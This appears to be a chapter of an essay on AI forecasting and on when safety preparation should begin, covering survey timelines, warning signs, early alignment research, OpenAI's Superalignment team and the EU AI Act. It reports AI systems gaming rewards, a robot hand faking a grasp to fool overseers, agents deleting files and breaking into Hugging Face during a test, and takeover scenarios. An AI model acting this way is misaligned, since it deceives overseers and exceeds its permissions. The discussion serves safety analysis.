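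### Four limits and how long they lasted

Common sense in language once looked like a limit that would last. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed testing it with puzzles called Winograd schemas, in which a reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit into the bag because it is too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the bag. In 2020 Etzioni tried one of these puzzles on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which couldn't answer. He wrote that it was hard to believe AI was about to take over the world when it couldn't understand the word "it". *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reprints his article with objections.

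By then the best systems were well ahead of Alexa. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky recalled a conference panelist who was confident that no system would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas within two years. That forecast seems to have been right, but only just. A commenter on the *Response* pointed out that in early 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 raised the best score for a language model from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. By the end of that year, systems that had trained on many similar puzzles scored about 90%. So AI systems had nearly overcome this limit when Etzioni used it to show how far away human-level AI was. Another commenter thought a fixed set of puzzles was a poor test because researchers can tune a system to it. He or she would have been more impressed by a machine that could handle questions from an expert trying to trip it up.

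The limit on reasoning through many steps lasted longer. In 2018 Marcus listed open-ended inference among the weaknesses of deep learning, and mathematical research is a demanding example of it. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. A year later the median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted such rapid progress, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

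Adversarial examples are still a problem. Critics did not predict when it would be solved, so there is no forecast to check, but defences have a poor record. In 2024 researchers tested three defences for the Go program KataGo against the kind of attack that had beaten it, and newly trained attackers beat all three. Performance on ordinary visual tasks is also uneven. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that a leading model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, which is consistent with the visual mistakes Kelly and colleagues found on questions that people find easy. Meanwhile, scores on a well-known coding test rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year.

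Physical work has also been slow to automate. Another speaker on the panel Yudkowsky described doubted that a robot would soon put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. In 2023 the researchers in AI Impacts' survey expected AI to be able to wire a new house by about 2040. Robots don't do that job today, so this forecast could be right, or even too early. But researchers haven't reliably predicted which work would be automated last. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, more of them named computing and mathematical jobs than any other kind.

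The four limits gave different amounts of time. One had almost disappeared before a prominent sceptic cited it, one lasted about eight years after Marcus named it, and two remain. Someone who knew in 2018 that a limit was real could not tell from that how long it would last.

### How the expected date moved

AI Impacts has asked researchers four times when HLMI will arrive. It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results. The table gives the year by which researchers as a group thought HLMI had a 50% chance of existing. The last column applies Russell's subtraction, assuming that HLMI would be dangerous and that safeguards take 30 years.

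| Survey | Even chance of HLMI by | Years away at the time | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2031 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2030 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2017 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2012 |

The expected wait shrank by 27 years in the eight years between the first survey and the last. A planner who trusted the 2016 date could have put the work off for fifteen years. By the end of 2024, the same planner would have found that the work should have started in 2012. These dates assume a preparation time of 30 years, which is an invented figure, and with ten years there would still be time to spare. But the sceptics seldom mentioned that a planner who waits for better information about the arrival date may get it after the deadline for starting.

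The surveys give only a rough date for HLMI. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half the researchers for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts averages the two, so the gap between them doesn't explain why the forecast date moved, but it leaves that date uncertain by more than a decade.

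Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, but their forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of those moved later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the shift in the HLMI forecast looks more like a change of mood than a recalculation. Researchers' estimates of the danger rose later. The median probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power went from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, according to Portfolio.

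Like the sceptics, some people worried about AI gave dates that were too late. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", a landmark for this group, estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when companies would have it. Its forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the report's disputed assumptions have held up, but judges its date about twenty years too late. So in 2020, someone who took the risk seriously and reasoned carefully about computing power could still expect human-level AI decades later than people with similar views expect it now.

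In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI known for expecting fast progress, graded 18 months of more recent forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like Navier–Stokes by the end of 2027.

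One of his explanations is that he had not appreciated that when ability grows steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it is only 8% after a year, and most observers would say the limit was holding. A year later it is 32%, and six months after that it is 64%. The early doublings are therefore the useful warning that a limit may soon fall, even though the scores are still low.

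Todd's scoring is limited because it covers only 18 months, he chose the forecasts, and many of them are about mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. He also says most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

### Why the wait could still be long

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, was forecasting something much harder than AI passing a mathematics test. Its definition requires a single commercial system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The date therefore depends on the occupation where AI takes longest to reach that standard. Someone can accept everything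 in Todd's scorecard and still expect this to take another two decades.

The headline dates are also earlier than the panel's full view, because they assume that the milestone happens this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying through gives roughly

- 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039
- 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050
- 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065

Without the assumption, the chance reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039, which would be a serious problem if safeguards take twenty years.

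The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the year's most striking results in mathematics, and its near-term forecasts already looked too slow. It expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put the figure at three hours and six minutes. This is a reason to suspect that the 2050 date will move earlier too, but the panel could have underestimated progress in software and still be right about professional work as a whole.

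A prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about AI, shows how that happens. In 2016 he predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than radiologists and the profession would be finished. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece against regulating AI, quotes his explanation of why this was "way early": cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and he had based his picture of the profession on a former student who disliked dealing with people and did nothing but read scans. The second mistake is easy to repeat with any test score, because a test usually measures the part of a job that is easiest to write down.

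Scott Alexander, the main writer of the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, expects AI much sooner than the panel but takes the reasons for delay seriously. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he puts the chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks progress might slow near the top of the human range, where there is less material to train on, and that AI might need to keep learning on the job in a way that written notes can't replace. He also expects a shortage of computing power around 2028. None of these is the brittleness that critics described in 2018, though the need to keep learning is close to their complaint that networks couldn't cope with whatever their training had left out.

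Forecasts have moved later as well as earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that three researchers associated with the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026. The trend toward earlier dates in the surveys therefore doesn't mean that next year's date must be earlier still.

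In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that predictions of imminent general AI were very wrong and did harm, because they gave AI companies free publicity and made governments eager to have the technology. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania agrees with the people who said AI would improve very fast, so he is puzzled that it has brought neither economic growth nor job losses. Slow diffusion may explain why it hasn't.

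Whether slow progress in physical work is reassuring depends on what a catastrophe requires. If AI could only displace people once it could run mines, factories and power stations without them, then the fact that no robot can yet wire a house is good evidence of a long wait. If AI could do great damage through hacking, or by persuading and paying people to act for it, the danger could be much closer than full automation, even if that is a century away. We can't settle this from the surveys. In 2024, researchers put the automation of every occupation at 2098, 56 years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

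### Etzioni's canaries

In a 2020 article, Etzioni proposed watching for warning signs instead of relying on forecasts. He named four achievements that would serve as canaries in the coal mine for AI, and wrote that once one of them happened there would be "ample time" to design off switches and decide what AI must not do. Until then, he thought Ng was entirely right to compare worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

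The first canary was AI that formulates its own learning problems. A person who wants to drive decides to take lessons, notices that parallel parking is going badly and practises it. In 2020, engineers did all of this for machines. AI companies are now trying to automate all of AI research, including choosing what to work on. They haven't finished, so this canary has given at most a partial warning.

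Self-driving cars were Etzioni's second canary, which he said would count only when they drove as well as people. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune also reported that California barred them from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The cars meet Etzioni's condition if the measure is average safety, but not if it is how they handle the unusual situations he worried about. He did not say which measure should decide.

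The third sign, AI doctors, would require systems that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues. It has not appeared in ordinary practice. Hinton says about a hundred systems for reading scans have federal approval, but Etzioni had already excluded that narrow part of a doctor's job.

The fourth was a limited version of the Turing test, in which a machine would hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. ChatGPT could do this when OpenAI released it in November 2022, less than three years after the article.

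If that conversation was the warning, the time it gave depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives in 2050, the warning came 28 years ahead, and if it arrives in 2029, seven. Of the three preparation times used earlier (10, 30 and 50 years), 28 years is enough only for the shortest, and seven years isn't enough for any. Etzioni gave no reason for expecting "ample" time, and the *Response* points out that his claims are in tension. A sign is useful as evidence that human-level AI is close only if it comes shortly before it, and the shorter the gap, the less time there is to prepare.

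Etzioni also compared planning for very unlikely disasters to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of infinite punishment makes it worth believing in God, however unlikely he is to exist. The *Response* answers that human-level AI arriving soon is much more likely than a house fire, which people insure against. That answer is fair as long as nobody relies on a vanishingly small probability, and a one-in-five chance by 2039 is much larger than that.

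*New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post by a reader who takes AI risk more seriously than Etzioni does, offers a better defence of his list. It argues that engineers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before anyone could widely deploy self-driving cars and AI doctors, so those signs would bring some preparation. Waymo's record supports this to some extent. But conversation came first, and it required the least safety work, because a company can release a chatbot that makes mistakes without making it as dependable as a self-driving car.

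### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, predicted that no sign of this kind would get people to act. He started from a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky took this to show that people hold back more from fear of looking foolish in front of others than from doubt about the fire.

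Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly for social reasons. Smoke is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, which usually means a drill or a fault, but once the alarm rings, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, and nobody looks silly for walking out. He argued that AI has no such alarm. Experts would keep disagreeing about how close general AI was until very late, and people waiting for a signal that it was acceptable to worry would not get one. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that those who wait will do nothing "until it’s too late to help much, in the best case".

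The reactions to 2026 are roughly what he predicted. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks AI advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade, and said this was "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). LeCun, speaking in Seoul that October, briefly mentioned mathematics as an exception. Even forecasters who respond to evidence do so gradually. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where level 8 means as much as a technology like electricity and level 10 means as much as the rise of humans. The experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

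Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to wait for consensus, but it has two weaknesses. The smoke in the experiment was real, so the result shows why people might ignore a danger but doesn't help anyone decide whether there is one. If it had been steam from a kettle, the students who stayed quiet would have been right. People also can't use the argument to decide when to start, because it applied equally well in 1967 and 2017, when there was no alarm either time.

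*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a method for choosing early warning signs of major AI progress so that governments could act on them. For a sign like the one on Etzioni's list about driving, someone has to say beforehand exactly what counts as driving like a person and what everyone will do when it happens. Otherwise, people will argue each time about whether it was really a sign.

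### From a distant danger to the next three years

Christiano helped invent the method that made chatbots usable, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. On 9 November 2026, in the first of three lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Hinton admitted at the same event that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed. Shivaune Field (2026) reported both statements in *'Sock puppets'*, for Forbes Australia.

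The transcript of Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) is more qualified than the headlines. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. He thought the chance would be something like a coin flip if people built AI by the fastest and easiest route, but hoped it was much lower because they won't. He said he had no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to work from, which Narayanan and Kapoor say such estimates lack. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that two months earlier he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. A 15% risk is high, but it is far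 from a prediction that the loss of control will happen.

He gives a short date because AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and if they succeed, each improvement could speed up the next. He cited a test in which AI systems attempt freelance jobs that take about ten hours. A year ago they did acceptable work less than 2% of the time, and now they do so about 40% of the time. He asked what would happen if machine learning changed as mathematics had in October, but granted that machine learning is messier and that experiments need scarce computing power. In September he thought sustained acceleration was as likely as not. By November he put the probability at about two in three, with low confidence. Some of the best evidence is private. He said three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic examining its data and had reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish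 the results.

This changes the argument a sceptic has to answer. In 2019 Russell could say that even if advanced AI was fifty years away, making it safe might take fifty years. Christiano doesn't need that argument, because he denies that advanced AI is far away. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that the world Christiano describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016, except for the timing. The account of why AI would be dangerous is largely the same, but the limits of deep learning no longer put the danger far in the future.

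The newer version is more urgent but easier to discredit. Christiano's September figures imply an 85% chance that nobody will have lost control of AI by the autumn of 2029. If nobody has, someone who initially gave equal weight to his view and to the view that the risk was practically zero should lower the weight on his from 50% to about 46% (0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 1) ≈ 0.46). Many people would lower it much further and say that the doomsayers had been wrong again. Russell's 2019 argument would be unaffected, because it never set a date.

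## How long preparation takes and whether early work helps

Russell's rule for how late preparation can safely start needs an arrival date and a preparation time. Forecasters have given arrival dates, though they disagree. The preparation times used so far, 10, 30 and 50 years, were invented. The rule also assumes that early work will still be useful when the danger comes, which Ng doubted.

### Alexander's five premises

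Scott Alexander, who later wrote most of the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, took up this doubt in an essay of 2015. The forum thread *SSC Discussion* reprints his argument, which has five premises:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, people will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above the human level.
3. Such AI will eventually be so powerful that human survival depends on its goals fitting with ours.
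4. Research that people can do now will improve the chances of getting those goals right.
5. Since people can start now, they probably should, because it would be unwise to wait until the need is obvious.

Alexander was more than 95% confident in each of the first three premises but only about 50% confident in each of the last two. If we use exactly those figures and the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95³ × 0.5², or about 21%. If the fifth follows from the fourth, the chance is about 43%. Either figure could justify cheap research, since people often try things that will probably fail, but neither would justify anything very expensive.

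One reader in the thread pointed out that the first premise is easier to accept than it looks. Someone could agree with it and still reasonably not worry about AI if they thought humanity was 99% likely to destroy itself before building advanced AI.

Most of Alexander's commenters accepted the first three premises but saw no point in working on the problem yet. They compared it to computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to solve hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box where German spies couldn't read them. LeCun makes the same objection with his comparison to the jet airliner.

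Alexander replied that nobody was proposing to write code in 2015 for a machine built in 2075. He wanted researchers to find problems that would affect almost any advanced AI, and gave three examples:

- People with electrodes in the brain's reward centres will press the button thousands of times an hour. A machine that learns from rewards might similarly seize control of its own reward signal.
- A machine that multiplies the size of every threat by its probability might obey anyone who makes a big enough threat, however absurd.
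- A machine might carry out an order literally, for example by ending world hunger through killing the hungry.

The first example has held up best. Today's agents learn from rewards, and many cheat to get a better score. The second has not become a practical problem so far. The third has partly held up. Language models usually understand what people mean, as Alexander thought they might, but they don't always act on it. So it was possible in 2015 to identify a real problem with systems nobody had built, but identifying it has not been enough to prevent it.

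The hacking comparison also supports the critics less than it seems to, because early work on general principles lasted. In September 1945, the mathematician Claude Shannon finished a classified report on the theory of secret codes. He showed that a message is unbreakable if its key is random, as long as the message, and never reused, a result cryptographers still teach. The result did nothing to protect the badly written, networked programs that hackers later attacked, which Shannon could not have examined. Early advice about particular machines would have been as useless as the locked box.

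Alexander also gave reasons for not leaving all the work to later researchers. AI might improve too quickly for them to keep up, or behave well only until people could no longer stop it. And 25 years, the median forecast for human-level AI at the time, might not be long enough. He noted that philosophers had worked on Pascal's wager for 345 years without finding a general solution. But that example doesn't favour an early start as clearly as he suggests, because a problem that has resisted 345 years of work may well resist another 25. Starting early makes the difference only for problems that researchers could solve with the extra years but not without them.

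### Ord's argument about timing

A year earlier, in July 2014, Ord had asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* which kinds of work people should do early. He thought people see the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to making AI safe may later find that a different part of the problem was more important, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that new tools have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades ahead was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

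Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. The sooner people change direction, the less effort they waste. Training helps for the rest of a career, and recruits can bring in further recruits. Ord thought work of this sort could plausibly be worth ten times as much early on as later.

A small example shows how growth can outweigh nearsightedness. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and grows by 20% a year, because its members recruit and teach others, until it levels off at 1,000 after about thirteen years. One researcher gives up a year of research to bring in one extra person, so the field stays 1% larger than it would have been until it is full. The extra work the field has gained after *t* years is

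extra researcher-years = (1.2ᵗ − 1) ÷ ln 1.2

| Dangerous AI arrives after | Extra researcher-years by then |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.4 |
| 5 years | 8 |
| 10 years | 28 |
| 13 years or more | 49 |

One year of recruiting yields about 49 years of other people's work if the danger is decades away, and the research it displaced was probably worth little. If the danger is two years away, recruiting yields only 2.4 years of work by people who are still learning the subject, and the recruiter might have done better to keep doing research. Recruiting also stops adding work once the field is full, because others would have filled the places anyway.

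Ord therefore advised putting more effort into direction and growth over the next decade, and more into specific research in the decades after that. But he said some early research is necessary to find out whether the risk is credible, to win academic respect for the subject, and to keep people interested in a movement that would otherwise be very abstract.

This answers Ng better than claiming that researchers in 2015 could have made superintelligence safe. Even if Ng was right that there was little productive engineering to do, it would still have made sense to train people who could do it later. But this argument depends on there being enough time for them to do it. The decade that Ord had in mind ended in 2024, and people who take Christiano's three years seriously have little reason to spend them on growth. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord starts from the fact that nobody knows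 when AI will transform the world, and argues that this uncertainty matters even more for how people divide the work than for what any one person does. Some can prepare for an early arrival while others build for a late one.

### Work that cannot be hurried

A larger field finishes sooner only if its members can work in parallel. Many people can search a model for flaws at the same time. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last one, extra people mostly have to wait. Preparation time is then roughly

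preparation time = years of sequential work + (researcher-years of divisible work ÷ number of researchers)

Suppose safeguards require 15 years of sequential work and 1,000 researcher-years of divisible work. A field of 100 researchers would take 25 years, and a field of 1,000 would take 16. Another tenfold increase would save less than a year. If dangerous AI arrives in 2049, the field of 100 has to start by 2024 and the field of 1,000 by 2033. A field of any size that starts after 2034 would finish too late.

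The size of the sequential part therefore matters a lot, and Ord was less certain about it than about anything else in his argument. His examples from business suggested that sequential work requires starting a couple of years ahead at most. He also mentioned *The Mythical Man-Month*, the engineer Fred Brooks's book about why adding programmers to a late project can make it later. If AI safety is like business software, rich companies could leave most of the work until quite late. But the parts of AI safety that depend on laws and treaties may be less like software, because governments can't negotiate faster just by hiring more people.

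### Three lines of early research

The history of the field gives some evidence about how long useful work takes. Three lines of research from the 2010s had very different results.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an agent from human preferences. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better clip in each. A model learned to predict these choices, and the agent then trained to get a high score from the model. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula.

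In early 2022, OpenAI used this approach to train a language model to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed in November, about five years after the first major paper on the approach, and millions of people used it. The research began before anyone had built the chatbots it helped to create, which is evidence against waiting for a finished design. LeCun could point out that the research relied on recent advances in deep learning, so researchers could not have done it in this form much before 2015.

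Ng had helped start an older version of this work. In 2000 he and Russell published methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behavior, and Ng's group at Stanford later used related methods to teach a model helicopter aerobatics. The research was meant to improve robots, not to protect people from superintelligence, but Russell's proposal for machines that learn what people want builds on it. So by 2015 Ng had already done some of the productive early work that he doubted was possible.

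The 2017 experiments also revealed a weakness that remains in 2026. A simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People can reward only what they can see, which becomes a bigger problem when an AI system's work is too complicated for them to check. The method may also have brought the danger closer, because it made chatbots useful enough to attract enormous investment. Christiano acknowledged in 2023 that it had sped AI up somewhat, but thought the research had been worth doing. Early safety work can therefore also change the arrival date, which the simple subtraction leaves out.

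The second line began in June 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues listed five practical problems in AI safety, using an imaginary cleaning robot as their example. All five still cause trouble:

| Problem | Example from 2016 | A related failure since |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way | An agent asked to free up storage deletes another team's file |
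| Reward hacking | It covers up a mess so that it can't see it | Agents cheat in up to 62.8% of Gray Swan's test runs |
| Oversight | It can't ask its owner about every decision | People can't check all of what agents do |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test |
| Changed surroundings | Habits learned in an office are dangerous in a factory | Agents behave worse under pressure than in ordinary tests |

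The list worked well as what Ord calls course setting. It gave ordinary machine learning researchers problems they could study on existing systems, and it described them accurately enough that they are still recognisable. It also provides a rare real figure for preparation time, which for this part of the work is more than ten years at the level of effort people actually made. Ten years of research, by a field that grew a great deal, have reduced these problems without solving any of them.

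The third line was the theory of idealised agents, which MIRI worked on for most of the 2010s. MIRI's researchers studied perfect reasoners mathematically, hoping that the results would apply to any sufficiently advanced AI. In 2015 they and a colleague at Oxford asked how to design an agent that would not resist being switched off or corrected, a property they called corrigibility. They showed that some simple proposals failed, and left the problem open. In 2016 they published a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The method was elegant but far too slow to run.

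AI companies don't build their systems on this theory. Anthropic still uses the term "corrigibility" in its written principles for its Claude models, but it tries to produce the behaviour by training and has no theorem that guarantees it. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected researchers to solve alignment in time. The theory could still become useful, and AI systems that are good at mathematics could now develop it further with little effort. But it lacked a connection to trained networks more than it lacked proofs. The work so far is close to the waste that Ord predicted for specific work done too early.

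These histories can't show what would have happened if everyone had waited until 2020, but they suggest that Ng was too pessimistic about finding productive work and that some safety researchers were too optimistic about theory. The most useful early research was on systems that existed at the time, with later, more capable systems in mind.

### OpenAI's four-year target

In the best-known attempt to set a deadline for alignment, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team on 5 July 2023. The team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, using 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on a very large scale.

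That December the team published an experiment on how people might supervise a system smarter than themselves. They used a small model about as capable as GPT-2 to produce the training labels for GPT-4. GPT-4 outperformed the small model, reaching roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, though it did worse than it could have with correct labels. The result was encouraging, but it didn't show whether the method would work if the stronger system was trying to deceive its supervisor.

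Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, ten months into its planned four years. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the 20% it was promised.

OpenAI's Superalignment team was supposed to build an automated AI researcher and use it to solve the alignment problem by July 2027. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself and stays aligned, and that it could not assume safety work would keep pace. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the original deadline. The weekend *Research acceleration* was published, OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily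 and for governments to impose safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

The four years are weak evidence about how long preparation takes, because they were a target and depended on AI doing most of the work. The episode is better evidence that preparation can lose its people and resources while product development continues. Planners who estimate how long safeguards would take with full support should add time in case that support doesn't last.

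### The timetable of the EU AI Act

Legislation provides firmer figures. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and the dates are public. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give most of them:

| Step | Date | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the law | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
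| Council and Parliament agree on it | 9 December 2023 | 2.6 |
| It enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3.3 |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 3.8 |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4.3 |
| Enforcement of those rules begins | 2 August 2026 | 5.3 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 | 6.6 |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside products apply | 2 August 2028 | 7.3 |

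The last two dates are new. According to the Council of the EU's June 2026 statement *Artificial Intelligence*, the high-risk rules had been due on 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them by sixteen months for stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Commission had only just published the first of those standards, on quality management. Passing the law took a little over three years, and building what companies and inspectors need to apply it will take longer.

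The Act also illustrates both sides of Ord's argument. The Commission drafted it before ChatGPT existed and sorted AI systems by their uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots. So the original proposal was nearsighted about what turned out to be the most important technology. But because a bill was already under negotiation, the legislators could add the chapter to it, and the new rules applied less than three years after ChatGPT came out. If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT and then taken as long as it did with the original bill, the same rules would have arrived in 2027.

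Governments may need more or less than seven years. They can act much faster in an emergency, and the Act is unusually broad, covering toys, lifts and bank loans. But it applies to only one part of the world and isn't designed to make a superintelligence safe. An international agreement with inspections could easily take longer. If dangerous AI arrives in 2029, a law proposed today on the same timetable would come into full effect about five years too late.

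### Whether AI can do the preparing

If people start safety research late, the remaining hope is that AI will do it for them. One reason OpenAI gives for automating research is that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. If thousands of such researchers can do decades of work in a year, starting in 2025 rather than 2015 might make little difference.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report from November, measures how far this has got. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half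 of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments.

OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), staff who worked on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for the company's two latest major models. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, said they had developed some ideas for the newer of the two models in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant. These interviews cover only one company, but they suggest that AI may start contributing ideas to capabilities research before safety research. One researcher had no confidence that people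 would keep their lead in ideas for long.

The time that OpenAI's researchers documented spending on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, mainly through hiring and transfers. The growth picked up after the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the sort of learning from failure that LeCun and Ng describe, and it shows that a company can expand safety work quickly when it wants to, but part of the effort came only after the accident.

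AI labour shortens preparation, but it can shorten the time until dangerous AI arrives by even more. Suppose, with invented figures, that dangerous AI is 40 years away at the present pace, and that safeguards take 20 years of research and then 10 years of negotiation and trials that AI can't speed up. People who start now would finish 10 years early. If AI makes all research five times faster, dangerous AI arrives in 8 years, but the safeguards take 4 + 10 = 14 years and are 6 years late.

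That example is unfair to the optimist because it assumes nothing slows down capabilities research. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, and computing power is also limited. If 10 of the 40 years go on building data centres and other work that AI can't speed up, dangerous AI arrives after 10 + 30 ÷ 5 = 16 years. The safeguards are then ready 2 years before it, but that margin is still down from 10 years. To keep the original margin, companies would have to direct more of the AI labour towards safety than towards capabilities, and they have a commercial reason to do the opposite.

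Safety research may also be harder to hand over to AI. A company can test whether a new training method raises a model's score, but it can't easily test whether a safeguard will hold against a system more capable than any that exists. An agent that cheats on ordinary tasks might also produce safety research that looks sound but isn't, and people would find that harder to detect than cheating on ordinary tasks.

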